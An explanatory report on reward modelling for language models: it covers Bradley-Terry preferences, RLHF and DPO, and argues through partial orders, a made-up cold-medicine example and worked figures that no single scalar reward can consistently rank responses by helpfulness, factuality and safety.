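# Why no single reward score can rank a language model's responses consistently by helpfulness, factuality and safety

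## How are a language model's responses scored and compared?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies turn one into a chat assistant partly by training it on judgements of quality. A person, or sometimes another model, compares two or more responses to the same request and records which is better, and training then makes the better kind of response more likely. Most methods reduce these judgements to a single number per response. The people judging care mainly about whether a response is helpful, true and safe, and the best response by one of these criteria may not be the best by another.

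The text a user enters is the prompt, and the text the model produces is the response (many papers write "completion"). A response is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the response so far, and the software draws one of them. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.18. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Training the model moves probability from some responses to others.

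Before preference training, developers train a base model to imitate good example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The base model has only learned to predict web text, so it may not answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, written π₀ below. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026), preference training starts from the reference model and stays near it, and the finished model's scores are compared with the reference model's. Current models also go through other stages, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes preference training as the stage for qualities that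 are hard to quantify.

### Helpfulness, factuality and safety

A criterion is a quality by which people judge responses. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives helpfulness, factuality and safety as examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) follows an older list, "helpful, honest and harmless". This OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

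Helpfulness is the degree to which a response does what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues define this to include both following the stated instruction and working out an unstated intention. Hired labellers judged helpfulness, but they were mostly reading other people's prompts, so they could only infer what the user had meant. The helpfulness principle in *UltraFeedback* (2023), a widely used dataset of responses with ratings by GPT-4, also includes giving accurate information, so a helpfulness rating can partly reflect factuality.

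Safety is the degree to which a response avoids harm to the user or anyone else. It is hard to rate because harm depends on how people use the text. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but found that answering required too much speculation. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

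Factuality is how well a response's claims match reality. A response can be factual while saying very little. The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal to answer passes, as does a true but irrelevant remark. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness separately.

Honesty differs from factuality, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A response is factual if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a man whose paranoia convinces him that a bribe has taken place. When he says so, his statement is honest but false. A response can also be factual without being honest, because, as *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out, a correct assertion counts as truthful whether or not the model believes it.

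*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another one. The benchmark gives the model an incentive to state something false, then asks about the same fact neutrally several times, and records a lie when the statement contradicts the neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation for Dutch government use, GPT-5 likewise had the highest factuality score of the models tested (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14).

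A labeller comparing two responses can check the claims in them but cannot see what the model believes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore measured truthfulness rather than honesty, and this report likewise uses factuality as a criterion.

### From a binary label to a reward

Some judges rate each response on a scale. In *UltraFeedback*, each response gets a separate rating from 1 to 5 on each criterion, called a criterion score. Other judges only compare responses. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. Tsoi and Dönmez, for example, treat the response with the higher criterion score as the preferred one and drop ties. The training program usually receives only a binary label, which records which response in a pair the judge preferred, but not the reason, the strength of the preference or the criterion. Lambert describes an early project in which labellers marked the strength of each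 preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced these marks to "better" and "worse" before training.

To get from such labels to numbers, researchers assume a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a scalar reward r, a single number, and supposes that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the two rewards:

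P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) gives the second form. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. This rises to about 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0. Because a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing these predictions, one cannot tell from the labels alone whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

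The formula does not specify what the reward measures. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the scalar represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator happened to use, and the model as a whole is a local approximation to a more complicated process.

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them. They take a language model and replace its last layer so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response together. This is the reward model. For each labelled pair, with y₁ the preferred response, they compute the loss

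−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

and adjust the model's parameters to make the average loss smaller. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1. The loss is then 0.31. If it puts the preferred response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on reward differences. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no judge has ever seen.

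Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts. For each prompt a labeller ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data had trained them 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. That sounds poor until one sees that the labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of pairs. (The resemblance to the 73% above is a coincidence. Two people who each independently choose y₁ with probability 0.73 agree about 61% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model many of these pairs must have been more clear-cut than a reward difference of 1.)

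### Training the policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that score well. Left alone, this process finds text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and look for the policy that maximises

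average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows quickly when the policy favours responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

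Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this method to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The maximisation has an exact solution. Put the reward and the penalty under one average, divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of log(π / π₀) − r / β. Apart from a term that does not involve π, that is itself a KL divergence, between the policy and a reweighted copy of the reference model. It reaches zero only when the two are equal, so the best policy is

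π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Take two responses that the reference model produces equally often and whose rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the best policy favours the better one by 2.7 to 1, which is again 73%. With β = 0.1, the setting of Tsoi and Dönmez, it does so by about 22,000 to 1. A preference that a quarter of judges would not share can thus become a near-certainty in the model's output.

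Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, and RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error instead. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round. They solved the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing except the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses, and both are easy to compute. Substituting it into the loss for reward models gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

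−log σ( β · log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β · log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) ),

averaged over the labelled pairs, with y₁ again the preferred response. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each training step then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

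DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and many open models have used it because it is much simpler to run. It still has a scalar reward, β · log(π / π₀), a single number per response that is fitted to the same binary labels under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. This is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

### Four responses to one prompt

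Suppose a user writes: "I have a bad cold and a long drive tomorrow. Which medicine should I take?" Some cold medicines cause drowsiness, so the choice also affects how safe the drive is. The table shows four possible responses and their scores out of ten on each criterion. Higher is better, so a high safety score means little risk. The responses and scores are made up for illustration.

A response's reward vector lists its scores on each criterion in a fixed order. Response A's reward vector is (9, 3, 6), for helpfulness, factuality and safety in that order.

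| Response | Content | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A full plan for the evening and the drive, with one false claim | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | An accurate comparison of ingredients, without the warning about drowsiness | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | Advice to take nothing and ask a pharmacist, with the risk slightly overstated | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| D | A shorter and less exact version of B | 5 | 8 | 2 |

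## When do several criteria rule out a single ranking?

In the example, the order from best to worst is A, B, D, C for helpfulness; B, D, C, A for factuality; and C, A, B, D for safety. One response dominates another when it scores strictly higher on every criterion. B dominates D because it scores one point more on each, so B is the better answer however a reader weighs the criteria. The other five pairs are conflicting, meaning that at least two criteria order them in opposite ways. For example, A is more helpful and safer than B but less factual, and C is safer and more factual than A but less helpful.

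Sun and colleagues argue that one number per response cannot in general capture several such orders. Leave out the prompt and write cₖ(y) for the score of response y on criterion k. Their claim is that there is in general no scalar function r for which

r(y) > r(y′) exactly when cₖ(y) > cₖ(y′) for every criterion k.

The paper gives no proof, and the line has more than one possible meaning. "For every criterion k" may apply to the whole line, so that r has to agree with helpfulness, factuality and safety separately. If it applies only to the right-hand side, r has to place y above y′ exactly when y dominates y′. A developer might also ask only that r place y above y′ whenever y dominates y′, leaving r free to rank the other pairs either way. Agreement with each criterion is almost never possible, an exact match with dominance is sometimes possible, and the one-way version is always possible.

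### Agreement with each criterion

If r agrees with each criterion, then for any two criteria j and k, cⱼ(y) > cⱼ(y′) exactly when r(y) > r(y′), which holds exactly when cₖ(y) > cₖ(y′). So all the criteria put the responses in the same order. Conversely, if all the criteria give the same order, any of them can serve as r.

A single ranking is therefore impossible if two criteria order even one pair of responses differently. If A is more helpful than B but B is more factual, the score would have to satisfy both r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(A). A single ranking is also impossible if one criterion ties two responses and another separates them. If three criteria ordered four responses independently and at random, all three orders would match with probability (1/24)², or 1 in 576.

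A single score that ranks responses consistently by every criterion seems to have little use, because where such a score exists, one of the criteria is enough to rank the responses.

### An exact match with dominance

Call two responses incomparable if neither dominates the other. In the example this is the same as conflicting, because no two responses have equal scores on any criterion. (With ties the two can come apart. If two responses are equally safe and one is better in the other respects, the criteria do not conflict, yet neither response scores strictly higher on all three.)

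If r has to match dominance exactly, it must give incomparable responses the same value. A is incomparable with both B and D, so r(A) = r(B) and r(A) = r(D), which means r(B) = r(D). But B dominates D, which requires r(B) > r(D), so no function r can match dominance exactly.

For any finite set of responses, the general condition for a single ranking is that incomparability is transitive, meaning that if y is incomparable with y′, and y′ with a third response z, then y is incomparable with z. This is necessary because r gives incomparable responses equal values, and equality is transitive.

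This condition is also sufficient. Let r(y) be the number of responses that y dominates. If y dominates y′, then y also dominates everything that y′ dominates, plus y′ itself, so r(y) > r(y′). Suppose instead that y and y′ are incomparable and y dominates some response z. Then y′ must dominate z as well. If z dominated y′, y would dominate y′ too, contradicting their incomparability. If y′ and z were incomparable, y and z would also be incomparable, because incomparability is transitive, but y dominates z. The same argument with y and y′ swapped shows that they dominate exactly the same responses, so r(y) = r(y′).

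The responses in a set that passes this test fall into tiers, and each response dominates everything in the lower tiers and nothing in its own. A set fails if it contains three responses where one dominates another and the third is incomparable with both. If three independent criteria each order three responses at random, 72 of the 216 equally likely combinations, or one in three, contain this pattern. Adding more responses can only raise the chance.

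Conflict alone does not rule out a single reward. Without D, the remaining responses A, B and C conflict in every pair, so incomparability is trivially transitive. A constant r then matches dominance exactly, because no response dominates another. But training with a constant reward would change nothing, since the best policy in the formula for RLHF would be the reference model itself.

Whether A, B and C are a counterexample to a single score also depends on whether equal rewards may mean "neither is better" or must mean "equally good". If "≥" replaces ">" on both sides of the claim, equal rewards must mean "equally good", and A and B alone make r impossible, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, but neither A nor B is at least as good as the other on every criterion. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2021) uses this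 stricter definition, under which a single function can represent an order only if every pair is comparable.

Two responses can be incomparable without being equally good. If A and D were equally good, any improvement to D should make it better than A. But B, which scores one point higher than D on every criterion, still does not dominate A.

In decision theory, the completeness axiom is the assumption that a person can always either prefer one of two options or call them equally good. The Bradley-Terry model includes this assumption. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) drop it and let the judge choose among four labels: first better, second better, equivalent, or incomparable. Developers commonly discard pairs on which a judge will not choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues instead treat a refusal to choose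 as information about where the criteria conflict, though they grant that it can also come from an ambiguous request or a confused judge.

Its choice model takes the differences between two options on each criterion and assigns a value to each of four labels. "The first is better" gets half the sum of the differences, and "the second is better" gets minus half the sum. "Equivalent" gets a constant α. "Incomparable" gets γ times the spread of the differences, plus a constant β, where the spread is the square root of the summed squared deviations from their mean. Each label's probability is the exponential of its value divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The settings γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0 meet the paper's conditions for three criteria. With these settings, the differences for A against B are 3, −6 and 3, and the model gives an 89% chance of "incomparable". For B against D the differences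 are 1, 1 and 1, so the spread is zero and "B is better" is the most likely label at 53%.

The extra label makes the model harder to fit. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the reward difference, so it has no misleading local minima with respect to that difference. Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more criteria, no model that behaves sensibly at the extremes can have this property.

### Never contradicting dominance

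The weakest requirement is that r(y) > r(y′) whenever y dominates y′. A function that meets it always exists. A weighted sum of the criterion scores works if the trade-off weights are non-negative and not all zero, because y scores higher than y′ on every criterion. The lowest of a response's three scores also works, as does its helpfulness score alone, or the number of responses it dominates, as used in the proof above. Hack and colleagues call such a function a strict monotone, and economists also call it a Richter-Peleg function.

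But r then has to order pairs that dominance leaves open. Since r(B) is greater than r(D), r(A) cannot equal both, so r places A above or below at least one of them, although the criteria conflict on both pairs. The same is true of C. Any r that respects dominance here therefore orders at least two conflicting pairs, and which pairs it orders depends on the choice of r. If r adds the criteria with equal weights, A, B and C each score 18 and D scores 15, so A and C rank above D. If r instead counts how many other responses each response dominates, B scores 1 and the other three score 0, so B ranks above A and C.

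If r has no ties, it produces a strict ranking. A strict ranking that preserves every relation in a partial order is a linear extension of that order. Four responses have 24 strict rankings. B is above D in exactly half of them, so 12 respect dominance, and dominance gives no reason to prefer any of those 12 over the others. If no response dominates another, every strict ranking is a linear extension. The InstructGPT labellers ranked up to nine responses per prompt, and nine responses with no dominance among them have 362,880 possible strict rankings.

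A score of this kind guarantees that no other response in the set dominates the one with the highest r, because a dominating response would have a higher r. D can therefore never come first. However, Hack and colleagues point out that maximising one such function may find only some of the undominated options. They illustrate this with the uncertainty of probability distributions, which works in the same way. One distribution is at least as uncertain as another if its largest probability is no larger, its two largest add up to no more, and so on. Compare p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The largest probability is higher in p (0.6 against 0.5), but the sum of the two largest is higher in q (0.9 against 0.8), so the two are incomparable.

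Shannon entropy, the usual single measure of uncertainty, and Rényi entropy of order 2 both respect this partial order, but they rank p and q differently. Shannon entropy is 0.950 for p and 0.943 for q, so p looks more uncertain. Rényi entropy is 0.82 for p and 0.87 for q, so q looks more uncertain. Neither measure is wrong, but choosing either one adds a judgement that the partial order does not contain.

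The choice of r is more limited when the task is to rank whole policies by their average reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward can then reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if a weighted sum of them produces that ranking.

### Several orders instead of one

Developers can avoid these forced choices by keeping the reward vector. Dominance is defined by comparing two responses' vectors entry by entry, so the vectors preserve all the information about it. Less obviously, vectors can represent every partial order in this way, including one that a judge states directly without assigning scores.

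A multi-utility representation is a set of functions such that y′ is at least as good as y exactly when no function gives y′ a lower value than y. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, developed the theory for incomplete preferences. As *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) notes, they showed that every preorder has such a representation. (A preorder is any transitive relation in which each item is at least as good as itself. It may contain both ties and incomparable pairs.)

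Hack and colleagues use a short version of the proof. For each response z, they define a function that is 1 for every response at least as good as z and 0 for the rest. If y′ is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that is 1 for y is also 1 for y′. Conversely, suppose every function that is 1 for y is also 1 for y′. The function defined for y is 1 for y itself, so it is also 1 for y′, which means that y′ is at least as good as y.

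This uses as many functions as there are responses, but usually far fewer are enough. In 1941, Dushnik and Miller introduced the order dimension of a partial order, which is the smallest number of total orders that agree on exactly the relations in the partial order. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) proved in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* that this is also the smallest number of components with which a vector of scores can reproduce the partial order.

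In the example, the number is two. The orders A, C, B, D and B, D, C, A both put B above D and rank every other pair in opposite ways. Numbering the places in each order from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst gives the vectors A (4, 1), B (2, 4), C (3, 2) and D (1, 3), which have the same dominance relation as the original three scores.

Each of the three criteria is still necessary. Without safety, B and D would both dominate C. Without factuality, A would dominate B and D, and without helpfulness, C would dominate A. The two orders above can replace the three criteria only because they do not measure any quality of the responses, so a labeller could not use them to judge responses.

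Some partial orders need three total orders to represent them. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives an example with six items, which can be thought of as three weak responses u, v and w and three strong responses U, V and W. Each weak response is worse than the two strong ones with different letters, and no other pair is comparable. Since u and U are incomparable, at least one of the total orders must put u above U. The same holds for v and V, and for w and W. No single order can do this for two letters. If an order put u above U and v above V, it would also have to keep U above v and V above u, which would put u above itself. Each letter therefore needs a separate order.

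Any finite set of responses can be represented with a finite number of functions, but Candeal also constructs an infinite partial order for which no finite number is enough. Drago, Mussi and Metelli proved in 2025 that finding the representation with the fewest functions is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In practice, developers specify their criteria beforehand, and the number of criteria is also fixed in advance in the four-label model.

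### How common should conflict be?

If dominance settled nearly every pair of responses in a dataset, all scores that respect dominance would rank the responses in nearly the same order. Probability theory gives a rough idea of how far from this case we should expect a dataset to be. The estimates below assume no ties.

If m criteria are independent and each is equally likely to rank either response of a pair higher, they all rank the first higher with probability (1/2)ᵐ and all rank the second higher with the same probability. They therefore all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 2¹⁻ᵐ, which is a half for two criteria, a quarter for three and an eighth for four.

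Criteria are rarely independent, because a careless response tends to be bad in several ways. Suppose that scores on two criteria follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and draw two responses independently. The difference between their scores on each criterion is then normal with mean zero, and the two differences also have correlation ρ. After rescaling, write them as u and ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·v, where u and v are independent standard normal variables. The point (u, v) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The sign of each difference depends on which side of a line through the origin the point falls, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(ρ). The signs differ in two opposite wedges of that angle, out of a full turn of 2π. Hence

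conflict rate = 2 · arccos(ρ) / 2π = arccos(ρ) / π.

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the equivalent formula for the chance that both differences are positive, and a corresponding one for three variables. With three criteria, the overall conflict rate is also half the sum of the three pairwise rates, whether or not the scores are normally distributed. This is because whenever the criteria are not unanimous on a pair of responses, two agree and the third differs, so exactly two of the three pairings of criteria conflict. In the example, helpfulness conflicts with factuality on three pairs of responses and with safety on three, and factuality conflicts with safety on four. These counts add up to ten, so there are five conflicting pairs of responses.

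| Correlation ρ between any two criteria | Conflict rate, two criteria | Conflict rate, three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 22% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 15% |

The rate at which two criteria disagree falls slowly as their correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider strong agreement, they still order one pair of responses in five in opposite ways.

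Kendall's rank correlation, κ, gives the conflict rate more directly. *A Sequential Learning Algorithm for Probabilistically Robust Controller Tuning* (2021), a control engineering paper, takes the difference between two random draws on each criterion and defines κ as the average product of the two differences' signs. The product is 1 when the criteria agree and −1 when they conflict, so the conflict rate is (1 − κ)/2 for any distribution without ties. A κ of 0.6 means a conflict rate of 20%.

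These figures can be misleading in either direction. Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties, which are neither agreement nor conflict. When a correlation is computed over a whole dataset, easy prompts may get high scores on everything and hard ones low scores. The criteria will then look well aligned even if they often conflict between responses to the same prompt, and only those comparisons matter for preference training. The pool of responses also matters, because mixing good responses with plainly bad ones creates many pairs in which one response dominates the other. Once all the dominated responses are removed, every remaining pair conflicts, ties aside, however high the correlation was in the full set.

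## What can a single score still express?

A developer could reply that none of this prevents a choice. Someone decides how much a point of helpfulness is worth in points of safety, and then writes the decision into the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores:

r(y) = w₁ · helpfulness(y) + w₂ · factuality(y) + w₃ · safety(y).

The trade-off weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are non-negative and sum to one. The developer is right that, with the weights fixed, r puts all responses to a prompt in one order, respects dominance and works with RLHF as it stands. Here are the scores of the four responses about cold medicine under three choices of weights.

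| Weights (helpfulness, factuality, safety) | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 | A, B, D, C |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 | B, C, D, A |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 4.1 | C, A, B, D |

Leaving out D, the ranking is A > B > C on helpfulness, B > C > A on factuality and C > A > B on safety. A's lead over B is 3w₁ − 6w₂ + 3w₃, which equals 3 − 9w₂ because the weights sum to one. A therefore beats B exactly when factuality has a weight below one third. Similarly, B beats C when safety has a weight below one third, and C beats A when helpfulness does. D always scores one point below B.

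Dominance left 12 possible strict rankings of the four responses, and each can be produced by some choice of weights. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35 produce the ranking C, B, D, A. Someone who sees only the final rewards can't tell which part of a ranking came from the criterion scores and which from the weights.

### Weights need units

With equal weights, the scores of A, B and C each add up to 18. Suppose the safety raters switch to a twenty-point scale, so that every safety score doubles. The sums become 24 for A, 21 for B and 27 for C, and the tie turns into the ranking C, A, B, even though the responses and everyone's opinions about what matters are the same. To apply the rule "safety counts as much as helpfulness", we therefore also need to specify how big a point is on each scale.

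Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves those preferences unchanged. Rescaling the rewards for a single criterion therefore doesn't change how that criterion ranks responses. But when the rewards for several criteria are added together, multiplying only one criterion's rewards can change the ranking.

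Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1 between two reward scores always means that 73% of choices go to the better response. This unit measures how predictably judges choose, and they can choose predictably even when the difference between the responses is trivial. Suppose 95% of judges agree that one response is more polite, and 73% agree that the other is safer. The politeness scores then differ by about 3 and the safety scores by about 1, so an equally weighted sum ranks the more polite response higher.

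*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists sensitivity to scale and mismatched calibration among the faults of using weighted sums of rewards to train language models. Even when the scales match well, the effect of a set of weights is hard to predict. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), Kim, Moondra and colleagues describe a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, chooses weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and may still get a model that doesn't behave as intended.

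Developers can at least check the weights against data before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that look things up before answering. The main reward is an F1 score from 0 to 1, which measures how well the answer matches the correct one. A bonus for progress in finding the right material also runs from 0 to 1 but has a coefficient of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a wrong one. To help choose this coefficient, the researchers tried several values on 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five attempts at the same task, and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts. Only 2,617 of the 7,680 pairs in those groups differ in F1. In the other two thirds, the answers tie on F1 and the bonus alone determines their order, however small its coefficient.

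### When the criteria interact

A weighted sum gives an extra point of helpfulness the same value whether the response is safe or dangerous. This is often wrong, because more detail improves a recipe for bread but makes a recipe for nerve gas worse.

Suppose a response can be vague or detailed, and its subject harmless or harmful. A sensible judge prefers the detailed response when the subject is harmless and the vague one when it is harmful. An additive score, which adds one number for the level of detail to another for the subject, cannot represent both preferences. The first requires a higher number for "detailed" than for "vague", and the second requires the opposite. The failure therefore affects every additive score, not only weighted sums.

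The judge violates preferential independence, which requires that the order of the options on some criteria stay the same whatever fixed values the other criteria take. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with three or more criteria that all matter, a continuous preference has an additive score exactly when every group of criteria is independent of the rest in this sense. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) discusses a stricter condition for choices that involve chance, called additive independence. It requires that preferences depend only on the chances of each score on each criterion, not on which scores occur together. For example, one coin toss might give either a helpful, safe response or a useless, dangerous one, while another gives either a helpful, dangerous response or a useless, safe one. Both tosses give a 50% chance of help and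 a 50% chance of safety, so an additive score must rate them equally. But someone who thinks that competent help with something dangerous is the worst case will prefer the first toss.

A weighted sum can still rank harmful responses correctly if added detail lowers their safety scores enough. But safety raters then have to judge how useful each response would be to a criminal, so they account for the interaction between detail and harm instead of the formula. The scores would miss that interaction if raters answered narrow questions, such as whether an output contained violent content, which InstructGPT labellers recorded.

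A single score can still describe the judge in this example. Numbering the four combinations 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference reproduces the judge's ranking exactly, but adding up a separate score for each criterion does not. The example also shows that dominance assumes a higher score on any criterion is an improvement. This assumption can fail when a harmful response becomes slightly less harmful but much more detailed, because the new version can dominate the earlier one and still be worse.

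### Absolute priority for one criterion

Some developers would refuse to trade safety for anything, so they want to compare responses by safety first and by helpfulness only when safety is equal. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words in a similar way, by the first letter and then by the second to break ties.

If safety and helpfulness are whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a scalar reward can rank responses by safety first and helpfulness second. One such reward is r = 11 · safety + helpfulness. One point of safety adds 11, more than the largest possible gap in helpfulness, so helpfulness can only break ties. For any finite set of responses, one can sort them from worst to best and use each response's position as its reward.

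If safety and helpfulness scores can take any value between 0 and 10, no single reward function can rank responses by safety first and use helpfulness to break ties, as Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose a function r did. At each safety level, r would give a response with helpfulness 10 a higher value than one with helpfulness 0, so some fraction would lie between the two values. The intervals for two different safety levels could not overlap, because r must score everything at the higher level above everything at the lower one. Each safety level would therefore have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many safety levels and only countably many fractions.

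A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the proof does not strictly apply to a trained reward model. In practice, though, when a reward model gives safety scores with many decimal places, two responses almost never tie, so helpfulness almost never matters. A response with a safety score of 8.9999 would lose to one with 9.0000 even if it were far more useful. The reward for search agents avoids this by giving correctness only partial priority. The bonus can change which of two responses ranks higher only when their answer scores differ by 0.25 or less.

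Even when there are only a few responses, the continuum returns if a model chooses among them at random, because their probabilities can vary continuously. For example, the best safe response might have a reward of 10, the worst safe response 0 and a catastrophic response minus one million. A model that produces the best response but has a 1 in 200,000 chance of producing the catastrophic one then has an expected reward of about 5, which is higher than the 0 for a model that always gives the worst safe response. A larger penalty lowers the probability of catastrophe at which the riskier model still scores higher, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

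Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the stricter attitude as an axiom, "Safety First", under which a prospect with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe prospect. They prove that two numbers are enough to express it: the probability of staying safe, and an expected reward that counts only when two options are equally safe. In their path-planning example, using a penalty instead of this rule produces a shorter route that cuts through the unsafe region.

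Such a rule may not be desirable for a chat assistant. A language model that samples its tokens gives almost every response some probability, so every policy carries some risk, and two policies will rarely carry exactly the same risk. The rule would then select the policy with the lowest risk and ignore helpfulness. Shakerinava and his co-authors acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only cases where one objective cannot be traded against another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

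### Ties and incomparable responses

A weighted sum can give A and D the same score, but a judge who cannot choose between them may not think they are equally good. When A and D are tied, B scores one point higher than A, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that this judge will prefer B to A 73% of the time, even if the judge cannot choose between A and B either.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. Chang also notes that two things may become comparable only for a particular use or in a particular context. For example, it may be obvious which of two responses is better for someone who will drive for six hours tomorrow, even if neither can be called better in general. This is a stronger objection to using the same weights for every prompt than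 to using a scalar reward, because a developer can vary the weights by prompt and still give each response a single number.

The assistant has to produce some response, so a developer may reasonably say that picking arbitrarily between incomparable options is no worse than any other method. But the reward stores an arbitrary pick as a preference, and training then magnifies it. Under the first set of weights, A leads B by 0.3. With β = 0.1 and equal probabilities in the reference model, the best policy produces A 20 times as often as B.

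### From single responses to whole policies

Preference training chooses a whole policy and not a single response, and here weighted sums turn out to be more powerful than they look. Write Jₖ(π) for the average score of policy π on criterion k:

Jₖ(π) = sum over all responses y of π(y) · cₖ(y).

Each average score is linear in the policy's response probabilities. If a company answers half of its users with policy π₁ and half with π₂, the average scores lie halfway between those of the two policies. Changing the split gives the other points on the line segment between them. The set of attainable averages is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

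Because the set of attainable average scores is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of those averages. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves one average without lowering another, so no attainable point is better on every criterion. The points that would be better on every criterion also form a convex region, and a flat surface can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. The tilt of this surface gives a weight for each criterion. None of the weights is negative, because the better region extends without limit as any score increases. The policy maximises the weighted sum with those weights.

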